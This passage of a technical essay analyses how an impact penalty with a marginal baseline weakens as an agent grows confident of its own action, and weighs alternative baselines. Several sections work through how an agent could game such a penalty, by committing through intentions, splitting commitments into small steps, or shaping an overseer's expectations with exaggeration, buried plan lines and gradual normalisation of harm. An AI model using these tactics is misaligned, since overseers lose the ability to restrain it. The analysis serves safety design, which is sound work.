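bias helps the designer, because an agent that has it would set p too low for harmful actions and incur more of the penalty it should.

### Happening to be predictable and trying to be

The loophole can cause a passive failure, in which the penalty stops restraining an agent that happens to be predictable. The agent can also actively game the penalty by making itself predictable.

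Passive failure requires only that the agent has a high p for a harmful action that serves its goal, and that it computes the penalty from its forecast at the moment of acting. It doesn't have to know the formula or plan ahead. The epsilon-greedy learner and the agent with a risky habit both meet these conditions without trying to avoid the penalty, so looking for deceptive intentions wouldn't reveal the problem.

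Active gaming requires more, because a safe agent has to get past the threshold. At p = 0.05, the risky action scores −0.79 and the safe one 0.01, so an agent that compares only its next actions stays safe. It also wouldn't reach the catastrophic policy by small improvements, because the average score falls as p rises from 0 to 0.38 and doesn't return to its starting value of 0.1 until p is about 0.76. To get there, the agent has to compare whole policies or long plans and understand that its future penalty depends on its future confidence.

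The agent also needs a way to raise p without incurring a large penalty. Signing a binding contract to take the risky action doesn't help if signing is also penalized. For the agent at p = 0.05, an unexpected signature would raise the forecast probability of catastrophe from 0.057 to 0.95. At μ = 2, the penalty would be 1.79, the same as for taking the risky action directly. The agent might avoid this penalty by committing itself through an intention instead, if the designer penalizes only physical actions.

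Splitting the commitment into small steps might also reduce the penalty, depending on how the designer measures distance. With total variation, the differences add up to at least 0.893 however many steps the agent takes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is roughly proportional to the square of a small change, so a hundred small changes add up to a far smaller penalty than one large one. Moving the forecast from 0.057 to 0.95 incurs a penalty of about 3.6 bits in one step, but only about 0.04 bits in total over a hundred equal steps. This calculation assumes that each step slightly changes the agent's forecast. If the agent had planned all hundred steps from the start, its forecast would already have been close to 0.95 before the first one, and the penalty would have been even smaller.

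Other impact penalties can also give an agent a reason to manipulate its own future choices. Attainable utility preservation can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would accept a loss to restrict what it can do later. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* attributes this to computing the penalty by optimising over the agent's own possible policies. To gain by restricting itself, such an agent has to change what it is able to do, whereas with the marginal baseline it only has to change what it expects to do.

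## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

The loophole depends on p, the probability that the agent assigns to its own action. Several philosophers deny that an agent should have any such probability while it is still deciding. If they are right, an agent choosing between the risky and the safe action has no p, and the marginal baseline P(w), which averages over the two actions, is undefined.

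Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn (1977) had already argued, in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, that models of decisions should contain no probabilities for acts the decision maker controls. This rule covers only the choice an agent is making now. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) points out that its supporters let onlookers assign probabilities to someone's choice, and let that person do so too before starting to deliberate.

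### Betting, control and usefulness

One argument concerns bets, which are a standard way to measure probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is 0.7. They should pay $1 for a bet that returns $2 if it rains, but they shouldn't pay $10 for a bet that returns $11, even though both bets would win them $1 if it rained. Now suppose the same two bets are about whether they will order red wine with dinner. Anyone who accepts either bet can order red wine and be $1 richer. If $1 is enough to make red wine their best option, they should accept either bet, and otherwise they should refuse both. Spohn concludes that bets on one's own acts reveal no probability, because whether to accept them depends on the gain and not on the odds.

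Levi (2007) extends the argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He considers an agent that prefers option a to option b and can buy, at price P, a bet that pays S if it chooses a. The agent can then choose a or b, with or without the bet. At any price below S, its best option is to buy the bet and choose a, which gains it S − P in addition to the value of a. It should therefore pay anything up to S, so its fair betting rate for a is 1. If fair betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will choose a, however slightly it prefers a to b.

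Levi thinks this certainty is incompatible with having a choice. A deliberating agent has to regard each option as something it might really do. If it is certain that it will choose a, then b is no longer a serious possibility, and so no longer an option. The same would happen in every decision, because a rational agent with probabilities for its options would be certain that it would choose one of the best, and only the best would remain options. The principles of rational choice would then never have anything to rule out. Levi therefore concludes that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to acts they control.

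An agent can predict its own behaviour without difficulty when it has no control over it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that controls a volunteer's behaviour and announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk from this evidence. By Levi's reasoning, the volunteer could also bet on the walk in the ordinary way, because the only choice left is whether to accept the bet.

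Spohn also argues that act probabilities are useless. Decision makers need to know what each act would lead to and how much they would like the results. They then choose the act they like best, however probable it was. Since an act's probability doesn't affect their choices or preferences, nobody could infer that probability from them.

### How well the arguments hold up

The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure p, but not that p doesn't exist. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. The bet interferes with the event it is about, as does a bet on one's own choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz likewise concluded that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than they seem. Levi replies that his argument was always conditional on treating the two as equal, and that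 he never claimed act probabilities were incoherent. He thinks an agent could have them but would have no use for them in deliberation. The designer of an artificial agent doesn't need bets to find p if the agent computes and stores it.

The argument from control requires the agent to be certain that it will choose rationally. Hájek answers that a rational agent can doubt its own rationality, and that even an agent with no such doubts may not yet know which option is best, since the purpose of deliberating is to find out. He adds that someone who is sure they will order the red wine can still order the white.

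Requiring every option to remain a serious possibility wouldn't close the loophole. An agent with p at 0.999 can still regard the safe action as something it might do, yet the penalty reflects only a thousandth of the true gap. Levi's version of the requirement is even weaker, since it allows a serious possibility to have probability zero. Only the stronger thesis that options have no probabilities at all would prevent the agent from computing the penalty.

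Spohn's argument that act probabilities are useless may be right about ordinary decisions, but it fails for an agent with this penalty. In the worked example, both scores depend on p, so the agent can't rank its actions without p, even if the designer didn't intend this.

The marginal baseline puts the probability of an act into the calculation of its expected utility, which even a defender of act probabilities would call a mistake. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks agents need beliefs about their own acts to understand how their decisions cause those acts. But he also holds that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that the probability of an act must stay out of this calculation. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the crowding-out view as the claim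 that it isn't rational to take predictions of one's own choice into account while deliberating. On that version, the agent may have a probability p for its own act, but the penalty still uses it improperly. These objections don't protect anyone from an agent that computes the formula as written.

Hájek also argues directly that deliberating agents can assign probabilities to their own acts. Someone still choosing a wine can judge that they are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. If a dean adds $10,000 to one of two job offers, a candidate who is still deciding naturally becomes more confident that they will accept it. The crowding-out view implies that these probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, although neither change is a response to evidence.

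Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are ordinary. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still weighing it. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, but she has no new figure yet. The deeper reason they offer for the gap is that, while someone is deciding, the question of what they will do turns into the question of what to do. A hotel guest who is asked at breakfast "Will you have toast?" considers whether to have toast, not how often they have ordered it before.

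This seems to be the most defensible part of the crowding-out view, but it concerns where an agent's knowledge of its choice comes from, so another part of the same machine can still forecast that choice. Liu and Price acknowledge that if a person carries a digital assistant that predicts their choices from their history, the two together form an "extended agent" to which the thesis doesn't apply. They doubt that this combination is an agent in the fullest sense, because the assistant takes no responsibility for the decision, but an impact penalty requires only the predicted probability.

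### What the dispute means for the penalty

If act probabilities don't exist during deliberation, the penalty fails in a different way. Spohn noticed that the overall probability of any event that depends on an act reveals the probability of the act. For the risky and the safe action, rearranging the law of total probability gives

p = (P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe|safe)) / (P(catastrophe|risky) − P(catastrophe|safe))

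For example, an overall forecast of 0.9406 gives p = 0.9306 / 0.94 = 0.99. So an agent without a p can't have an overall forecast of catastrophe. Only variables independent of the agent's choice still have an overall forecast, and these would add nothing to the penalty anyway. Removing p therefore closes the loophole, but it also removes the penalty for both safe and dangerous actions.

The agent could still compare the risky action with one stated alternative. This needs only P(w|risky) and P(w|safe), but the agent would have to treat them as basic quantities instead of defining them in the usual way, as ratios with the probability of an act in the denominator. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, thought people could have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p.

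The timing also matters, because the crowding-out view applies only until the agent decides. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) allows that an agent that has formed an intention may believe it will act on it. If the program computes the penalty after the decision but before the action, p is close to 1 and the penalty is close to zero, even on Spohn's view. The program could instead use the last p it stored before deliberation began, much as Marple might remember her 75%, but an agent that habitually takes a risky action would have stored a high p for it, so the penalty would still be small.

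If deliberating agents do have act probabilities, the loophole remains, and Joyce's account of them makes it look worse. He argues that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, so a free agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. Such an agent could have a long record of safe behaviour and still be entitled to become confident that it will take the risky action, which would remove most of the penalty. In Joyce's model, as in Skyrms's, deliberation normally ends in certainty, so p would weaken the penalty most just as the agent was ready to act.

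Some designs for artificial agents explicitly include self-prediction. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that could, in principle, earn the most reward possible in any computable environment by searching over all its future actions. A variant called Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour instead. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may also work this way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

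The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) have a "self-model", which gives the probability of each possible next action, and an "environment model", which gives the probability of what the agent will observe after each action. Multiplying the two and summing over all actions gives the marginal baseline for the next observation. Such an agent's overall forecast would be this average, whatever philosophers conclude about human deliberation.

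A forecasting module might still be unable to predict some agents. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choice isn't always predictable, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in how it decides. An agent that looks up the forecast and does the opposite would be a simple example. The marginal penalty makes prediction easier because it favours whichever action is forecast.

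### Why the same formula is harmless in Jeffrey's theory

The factor 1 − p also appears in Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, where it causes no problem. Jeffrey treats acts, circumstances and outcomes as propositions, and gives each proposition A a desirability V(A), which is how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that A was true. If A can come true in several ways, V(A) is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by the probability of each given A.

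Let T be a proposition that is always true, such as "it will rain or it won't". Learning T is no news at all, so V(T) is how well the agent expects things to go anyway. T can come true with A or without it, and the averaging rule gives

V(T) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(not A)

V(A) − V(T) = (1 − p) × (V(A) − V(not A))

This is the identity behind the loophole, with desirabilities in place of probabilities, and V(T) plays the part of the marginal baseline.

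Suppose an agent with no impact penalty values the risky action at 1 and the safe action at 0.1, as in the worked example. The table compares the news value of each action, measured from V(T), with the difference between the two actions' penalties under the marginal baseline.

| Self-prediction p (risky action) | News value of risky action | News value of safe action | Risky action's lead in news value | Risky penalty minus safe penalty |
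|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.891 | −0.009 | 0.9 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | −0.891 | 0.9 | −0.921 |

The news values change with p, but the risky action's is always 0.9 higher than the safe action's. The agent can rank its actions by comparing V(risky) with V(safe). Subtracting the same V(T) from both doesn't change the result, so the agent doesn't need to know V(T). This is why, as Levi notes, a theory that uses only the probabilities of consequences given each act assigns acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's, without any act probabilities. Levi rejects Jeffrey's theory for including act probabilities, but removing them wouldn't change the ranking.

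The difference between the penalties, by contrast, changes sign as p rises. The penalty also subtracts a common baseline from each forecast, but it then takes the absolute value of the result. Before that step, the risky action shifts the probability of catastrophe by 0.94 × (1 − p) and the safe action shifts it by −0.94 × p. These shifts always differ by 0.94, so a penalty on the signed shift would count against the risky action by the same amount at every p. With the absolute value, the safe action at p = 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.93 for reducing the probability of catastrophe by 0.93.

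Conditioning on the action therefore isn't enough to create the loophole, since Jeffrey's theory also conditions on the action and doesn't have it. The loophole comes from measuring distance from a baseline that moves with p. Keeping the sign of the shift would fix the two-action example, but only because the designer already knows that the catastrophe is the bad outcome. Over all possible worlds, the signed shifts always add up to zero, because when some worlds gain probability, others lose the same amount. A useful penalty based on signed shifts would have to give more weight to the worse worlds. The designer would then have to say which worlds are worse, and impact penalties are supposed to make that unnecessary.

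## Changing whose expectation forms the baseline

The factor 1 − p appears because the marginal baseline averages over the agent's possible actions and uses the agent's own probabilities as weights. A designer could keep the comparison between the forecast given the action and an overall forecast, but take the weights from somewhere else, such as a fixed rule, the agent's beliefs last week or a human overseer. Let q be the weight that the chosen source gives to the risky action. The algebra is the same for any weights, so the registered gaps are

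risky action: 0.94 × (1 − q)

safe action: 0.94 × q

As with p, the penalty favours the safe action only if q is below one half. In the worked example, where the risky action is worth 0.9 more under u, the agent chooses the safe action when μ × 0.94 × (1 − 2q) is more than 0.9. This requires a μ above about 0.98 at q = 0.01, 2.4 at q = 0.3 and 9.6 at q = 0.45. The usefulness of a source therefore depends on how much weight it gives to harmful actions and whether the agent can raise that weight.

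### The agent's current policy

If the weights come from the agent's current policy, q is just an accurate p and the loophole stays open. Reinforcement learning uses this comparison constantly, though for other purposes. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take. The difference is the advantage of the action:

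A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) point out in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the advantage averages zero under the policy, so the action a deterministic policy chooses has an advantage of exactly zero. With Q at 1 for the risky action and 0.1 for the safe one, the advantages equal the news values from Jeffrey's theory. They are harmless in a learning algorithm that only ranks actions, for the same reason as in Jeffrey's theory.

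Treating the size of such a difference as a measure of impact causes problems. *Learning Impact in RL*, a forum post partly inspired by the advantage function, suggests splitting a learned model of the environment into two networks, one for the "passive dynamics" and one for the agent's impact. Suppose the passive network takes only the current situation as input and is trained on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the passive network can learn to predict the results of that action too, which leaves nothing for the impact network to predict.

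Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) also used this comparison as a reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted agents to learn to coordinate, so they rewarded each agent for influencing the others. After acting, the agent predicts how a neighbour would have behaved after each action the agent could have taken. It then averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding action. The reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the neighbour's behaviour given the actual action and this average.

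The influence reward was tested in two games where five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when the agents strip an area. Ordinary learners collected 89 points between them in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. The basic influence reward raised these totals to 190 and 1,073, and a version in which each agent learned its own model of the others reached 392 and 588. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when going after an apple, so neighbours that couldn't see the apples could read its movements as a signal. In another test, an agent could free a companion from a box or go and eat. Ordinary learners never opened the box once training had settled, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs.

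The reward for an action can't exceed −log q, for the same reason that limited the penalty earlier. Suppose a neighbour heads for the apples with probability 0.9 if the agent moves right and 0.1 if it stays put. If the agent is equally likely to do either, moving right earns it 0.53 bits. If it moves right 99% of the time, the same move earns only 0.0005 bits, even though the neighbour responds just as strongly. An agent certain to open the box at the same step in every run would earn nothing for opening it.

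This bears on whether conditional probability is to blame for the loophole. Jaques and colleagues don't rely on ordinary conditioning. They replace the agent's action by hand in a causal model and hold the neighbour's view and memory fixed, so that a common cause can't pass for influence. The reward still vanishes for a predictable agent, because the baseline still averages over the agent's policy:

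Σ q(a′) × P(w|do(a′)) approaches P(w|do(a)) as q(a) approaches 1

Changing the distance doesn't help either. The reward worked about as well when tested with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded, but that divergence, like any distance, is zero between two identical forecasts.

The formula as written takes the weights from what the neighbour can observe. An agent that sees an apple and always walks towards it can be certain of its next step while a neighbour that can't see the apple is still unsure, and the reward is then positive. The reward is zero only when the neighbour can predict the action, so this formula is similar to the overseer's baseline.

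A recent successor, *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026), still averages over the agent's policy but subtracts the average at a different point. Its method rewards an agent for the size of the change its action makes, minus the average size of the change over its current policy. In simulated battles against opponents with unfamiliar strategies, teams trained this way won 59.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the standard algorithm it builds on. Without the counterfactual comparison, the win rate in the medium-sized tests fell from 56.5% to 17.0%. The subtraction evidently helps an agent learn which of its actions caused more change than usual, although a deterministic policy always earns zero.

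As a penalty, this formula would differ from the marginal baseline because it measures the size of each change before subtracting the average. That average is the same for both actions and cancels when the agent compares them, so a confident agent would still be penalized more for a big change than for a small one. However, the penalty averages zero under every policy, so it wouldn't affect an agent that compares whole policies. The formula also measures each change from the present state of the world, which would bring back the problem of the restaurant agent that took the sushi off the belt.

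*MAGIC (2026)*, another method for teams of agents, replaces an agent's action with a different one and compares its teammates' predicted futures under the two actions. This part of the measure doesn't shrink as the agent becomes predictable. However, the method then filters the score by the team's advantage, which does depend on the policy.

### A fixed distribution over actions

A designer could instead write the weights down in advance. The agent's confidence then doesn't affect the penalty, so the agent can't lower the penalty through habit, deliberation or a signed contract. This closes the loophole as described so far, but the designer has to find suitable weights.

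With equal weights, the baseline depends on the share of available options that are dangerous, even though the weighting looks neutral. With one risky and one safe action, q = 0.5, so both actions have a gap of 0.47 and the agent takes the risky action at any μ. With four dangerous plans and one safe plan, the baseline probability of catastrophe is 0.762, so each dangerous plan has a gap of 0.188 and the safe plan has a gap of 0.752. With one dangerous plan and 99 safe ones, the dangerous plan has a gap of 0.9306 and each safe plan 0.0094, so the larger penalty falls on the dangerous plan, as the designer wants.

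The result therefore depends on how the designer divides up the possible actions. If the designer splits "press the button" into "press it with the left arm" and "press it with the right arm", the baseline changes even though the world hasn't. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* runs into the same problem when measuring an agent's influence. An agent's body and surroundings don't provide a default distribution over actions, and a uniform one is misleading in the example with 100 actions.

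In the version of their network used for experiments, Wang and colleagues subtract the plain average over all actions instead of the policy's average. They accept that the results are off by a constant because training is more stable and the ranking of actions doesn't change. The same substitution is less safe in an impact penalty, which takes the absolute value after subtracting, so shifting its baseline can reverse the ranking.

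A default policy is a more promising baseline. If it takes the safe action 99% of the time, the risky action registers 0.9306 whatever the agent expects to do. A default policy that puts all its weight on one action is the familiar null action. Any less certain default policy discounts harm that it sometimes does itself. If a designer takes the weights from the records of human staff who chose the risky action in 30% of cases, the risky action registers 0.658 and the safe one 0.282. The agent can't increase this discount, which comes from the designer's choice of weights.

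### What an agent could do

Empowerment, the maximum mutual information over all action distributions, uses no particular set of weights. In the notation used here, the definition in *Efficient Empowerment (2015)* reads

empowerment = max over q of Σ q(a) × D(P(w|a) ‖ P(w))

where P(w) is the average forecast under the same weights q. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel, with actions as the signals sent and later states as the signals received. For the risky and the safe action, the best weights are about 0.48 and 0.52 and the empowerment is 0.82 bits. It stays at 0.82 bits however sure the agent is of the risky action.

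The weights that give the maximum are used only to measure empowerment. *Empowerment (2013)* warns that they differ from the probabilities with which an empowerment-seeking agent chooses its actions, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation (2014)* describes empowerment as concerning potential actions, not actual ones.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) distinguishes the influence a person could have from the influence their behaviour generates, measuring both in bits. Someone who pursues a known goal by a fixed rule generates none, however much they change the world. Across 50,000 randomly generated situations, people could have had 0.585 bits of influence on average, and simulated goal-seekers generated 0.497. All of the 0.497 came from not knowing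 in advance which goal the person had. The paper concludes that generating as much information as possible conflicts with pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness that pursuing a goal tends to remove.

The distinction is easy to lose when researchers estimate empowerment from behaviour. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) propose using empowerment to evaluate agents without writing tasks for them, partly in the hope of noticing agents that pursue goals nobody is testing for. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information under the agent's current policy, without maximising over possible policies. It tracked task performance well in text games, web browsing and tool use. But in any situation where an agent always made the same move, it would score zero, however decisive the move was. In the text games, the researchers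 gave the agents randomly chosen goals that the estimator didn't see, which probably kept the actions varied enough for the measure to work. It would have more difficulty with an agent that had one fixed hidden goal.

A designer could still penalize an action by how much it raises the agent's true empowerment afterwards. This would discourage the agent from gathering power, and the penalty wouldn't depend on the agent's predictions of its own behavior. It is a different kind of penalty, though, because a catastrophe needn't leave the agent with more options and might leave it with fewer. Empowerment also counts influence over things that don't matter. In one example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a board of seven idle switches gives a person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps, while an assistant that lets them reach any of four goals they might have gives only 3.7. An agent would therefore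 be penalized more for acquiring the seven switches than for acquiring a single switch connected to a missile.

*Learning Impact in RL* ends with an idea that uses both quantities: the agent would learn how to have the largest possible impact, and use that knowledge to keep its actual impact small. The first part could be something like empowerment, but keeping actual impact small still requires a measure of what a particular action does, and therefore a baseline.

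A measure of social influence could also use the maximum. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups (2026)* has each agent maximise control over its own future and treats the other agents as interference, but it notes that empowerment could in principle quantify influence over others. Such a measure wouldn't fall to zero for a predictable agent, though it would again describe the agent's position rather than its conduct.

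### The agent's beliefs before it deliberated

If deliberation makes an agent confident, a designer might use the forecast the agent had before it began. Suppose an agent starts at p = 0.05 and, for whatever reason, talks itself into the risky action:

| Stage | Self-prediction p | Forecast of catastrophe | Shift since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberating | 0.05 | 0.057 | |
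| After a first look at the payoffs | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.235 |
| After more thought | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.376 |
| After deciding | 0.99 | 0.9406 | 0.2726 |
| After acting | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0094 |

The shifts add up to 0.893, which is the whole distance from 0.057 to 0.95. They could have added up to more, but not to less. For any event, the difference between the first and the last probability is at most the sum of the differences along the way. Total variation is the largest such difference over all events, so it follows the same rule, known as the triangle inequality:

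distance(first, last) ≤ distance(first, second) + distance(second, third) + …

An agent that incurs a penalty for every shift therefore can't save anything by dividing a large change into small ones. (The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't obey this inequality, which is why a hundred small commitments came out so cheap earlier.)

The guarantee fails if any steps are exempt from the penalty. If only physical actions count, the agent in the table incurs a penalty only for the last row, which is 0.0094, about 1% of the total. The other 99% comes from steps where the agent was thinking, which are exempt.

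Penalizing changes in the agent's forecast while it deliberates would close the gap, but it would also give the agent a reason to think as little as possible. Suppose another agent also starts at p = 0.05, considers the risky action seriously enough to reach 0.7, then sees the danger and settles firmly on the safe action. Its forecast rises from 0.057 to 0.668 and then falls to 0.01, and the two changes add up to 1.269. This agent avoids the catastrophe but incurs a larger penalty than the first agent, which causes it.

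A better method ignores the route and compares the final forecast with a frozen copy of the first one. The risky action then registers 0.893 and the safe one 0.047, however much the agent hesitated. But the agent also learns about the world while it thinks, and a fully frozen forecast leaves out what it learns. If it discovers that a neighbour is about to build a house, the frozen forecast still shows an empty plot, so stopping the builders would bring the world closer to the baseline. The designer should therefore freeze only the action weights and let the agent keep updating its forecast for each action. The baseline is then a fixed distribution over actions, with weights supplied by the agent's earlier self.

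Those weights are only useful if the agent's earlier self was a poor predictor of its choice. Suppose the agent can predict its decision before deliberating, because its model draws on its source code or a long record of its choices. Its p is then already 0.99 before deliberation, and the frozen baseline gives 0.0094 for the risky action, as the current baseline does. Improving the agent's self-model therefore weakens the penalty even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. This is undesirable in a safety measure, since designers usually want agents to forecast well.

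Using an earlier model helps only if that model can't predict the agent's later actions. The designer must also avoid refreshing the snapshot. If the program stores new weights every morning at nine, an agent can decide at eight what it will do that afternoon, and the new weights will reflect that decision. A single snapshot from before training avoids this, but an untrained model's guesses about its future actions are close to arbitrary, so the designer might as well choose the weights directly. Hiding the agent's code and history from the earlier model also amounts to choosing the weights directly.

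### An overseer's expectation

The weights could also come from the overseer, the person responsible for the agent. The agent's impact would then be how much the overseer's expectations would change if they learned what the agent is doing.

This fits how people ordinarily judge impact. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, imagines people who grew up expecting the sun to explode. Learning that it won't would be a big deal to them but would mean nothing to anyone who never expected an explosion. Turner concludes that impact is comparative. In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, the next post in the series, he adds that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. A taxi driver who learns a passenger's destination changes route, but the news doesn't feel impactful in this sense if all destinations are equally good. *Decision Affect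 Theory* (Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) supports the role of expectation with two experiments on monetary gambles, in which unexpected outcomes had a greater emotional impact than expected ones.

Using the overseer's expectation as the baseline also gives sensible results for useful work. Passengers wouldn't say an autopilot had a large impact by landing a plane as usual, but compared with an autopilot that does nothing, the impact is enormous. Measured against the overseer's expectation, the routine landing has almost no impact, while an unexplained dive has a large one.

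Using the overseer's expectation as the baseline helps most against secret plans. An agent may be 99.9% sure that it will take the risky action while its overseer thinks the chance is one in a thousand. The action's measured impact is then 0.00094 against the agent's own baseline and 0.939 against the overseer's. The agent can't change the second figure through private deliberation, self-simulation or habits formed out of the overseer's sight.

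The penalty is small, however, for harm that the overseer expects. If a plant's control system has released waste into a river every night for years, its overseer expects another release tonight, so that release is penalised little. A catastrophe that the agent has announced in advance also gets a small penalty, because the formula includes what the overseer expects but not what they approve of. An overseer who distrusts the agent is therefore worse protected than one who trusts it. At q = 0.6, the risky action gets a penalty of 0.376 and the safe one 0.564, because good behaviour would surprise the overseer more.

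The overseer may also expect the action without knowing its effects. Suppose the overseer is 99% sure that the agent will take the risky action but thinks either action has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A penalty computed entirely from the overseer's beliefs is zero. A designer could instead compare the agent's forecast given the action, 0.95, with the overseer's overall forecast, 0.01. The penalty is then the full 0.94, so the agent can't escape it by announcing an action and keeping quiet about its effects. But this version also penalizes every other disagreement between the agent and the overseer. An agent that knows more than its overseer about tomorrow's weather would be penalized even if it did nothing, and might be able to reduce the penalty by making the overseer's mistaken forecast come true.

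The agent also gains from changing what the overseer expects. Disclosing a plan early enough for the overseer to object is a welcome way to do this, but the agent could also exaggerate how inevitable an outcome is, bury one alarming line in a long list of plans, or increase the nightly discharge so gradually that each new level soon seems normal. It could learn these tactics without being taught. The agent in Cleanup learned to signal with its movements because it earned a reward for changing what its neighbours did. Jaques and colleagues argue that their agents had no reason to send unreliable messages, since a liar would lose influence over repeated encounters, but add that this may not hold for a single encounter. An agent planning one irreversible act is in a similar position, because it doesn't need the overseer to believe it afterwards.

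An announcement changes the overseer's forecast much as deliberation changes the agent's, and a designer can account for both in the same way. Suppose an announcement raises the overseer's q from 0.05 to 0.99. If the announcement counts as an action, it incurs a penalty of 0.8836 and the risky action adds 0.0094, for a total of 0.893. The agent would have incurred exactly the same penalty by acting without warning. This also matches how people feel. The residents below the dam were upset on the day the city announced the demolition, and much less so by Monday.

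Penalizing the agent for announcements removes the reward for honest disclosure as well as for manipulation. It also covers only the expectations the agent itself creates. If newspapers, rival companies or earlier machines have already convinced the overseer that this sort of harm is bound to happen, the agent gets the reduced penalty without having said anything.

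## Comparing with the action not taken

Whoever supplies the weights, an overall forecast includes some chance that the agent takes the very action under judgement. That part of the forecast already contains the action's effects and so hides them. The nearest repair is to leave it out, and compare the forecast given the action with the forecast given that the agent doesn't take it:

P(w|a) − P(w|not a)

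This is the marginal comparison divided by the agent's doubt, 1 − p, so the gap for the risky action is its true value, 0.94, at every p. If only the risky action incurs the penalty, any μ above 0.96 again makes the safe action score higher in the worked example.

The condition about the risky action is essential. A distance is the same in both directions, so when there are only two actions, the safe one also has a distance of 0.94. If the penalty applies to both, it cancels out and the agent chooses the risky action at any μ. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which action counts as not acting and exempt it. Suppose from here on that the safe action is exempt.

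### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty while trying to measure how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H. A common proposal is to measure how much learning E would raise the probability of H, which is P(H|E) − P(H). In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that evidence someone is already certain of then supports nothing, because P(H|E) equals P(H) when P(E) is 1. Yet physicists regarded an anomaly in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein showed that the theory explained it. An impact penalty has the same loophole if E is an action and H is a catastrophe, because the difference is zero when the agent is already certain it will take the action.

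Christensen (1999) argues in *Measuring Confirmation* that even if nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, the measured support from E still shrinks towards zero as P(E) approaches 1. The usual measure counts only the further support that E would give if a person became fully certain of it, and leaves out the support that E already gives. Similarly, a penalty with the marginal baseline leaves out the change that the agent has already built into its forecast.

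Christensen's remedy is to divide the usual measure of support, P(H|E) − P(H), by P(not E), which gives P(H|E) − P(H|not E). James Joyce defends the same measure. Christensen illustrates it with a fair die rolled out of sight. A low number (1, 2 or 3) is odd with probability 2/3, and a high number with probability 1/3. If a person then becomes 99% sure that the number is low, their probability that it is odd rises to 0.663. The usual measure of how much "low" supports "odd" falls from 0.167 to 0.003, but Christensen's stays at 1/3.

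Other popular measures don't solve the problem. The statistician I. J. Good divided the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, so a ratio of 1 means no support. In the die example, this ratio falls from 2 to about 1.01. For the risky action and the catastrophe, it falls from about 21 at p = 0.5 to 1.02 at p = 0.999. If a designer based R on such ratios, a near-certain action would again count as almost no change.

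Christensen's measure stays constant as long as whatever makes the person more confident of E doesn't change P(H|E) or P(H|not E). New information about a die can easily meet this condition, but an agent's decision about what to do may not.

### Objections to the measure

Christensen doesn't think the measure fully captures what people mean by evidence. One of his counterexamples is about someone who wonders whether deer live in a wood. Either droppings or a shed antler would be strong evidence that they do. Once the person has found both, the measure counts each as almost no evidence, because each makes little difference when the other is already known. Oddly, it still counts the claim that at least one of the two is there as strong evidence.

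Impact has the same problem with redundant actions. Suppose an agent is about to set off two bombs under a dam, each of which would destroy the dam with probability 0.95. The agent is 99% sure that it will set off each one, and the two decisions are independent. Setting off each bomb has an impact of only 0.057, because the other would probably destroy the dam anyway. Setting off at least one has an impact of nearly 1. A designer who scores actions one at a time would therefore miss most of the damage, and an agent could lower its penalty by adding a second bomb.

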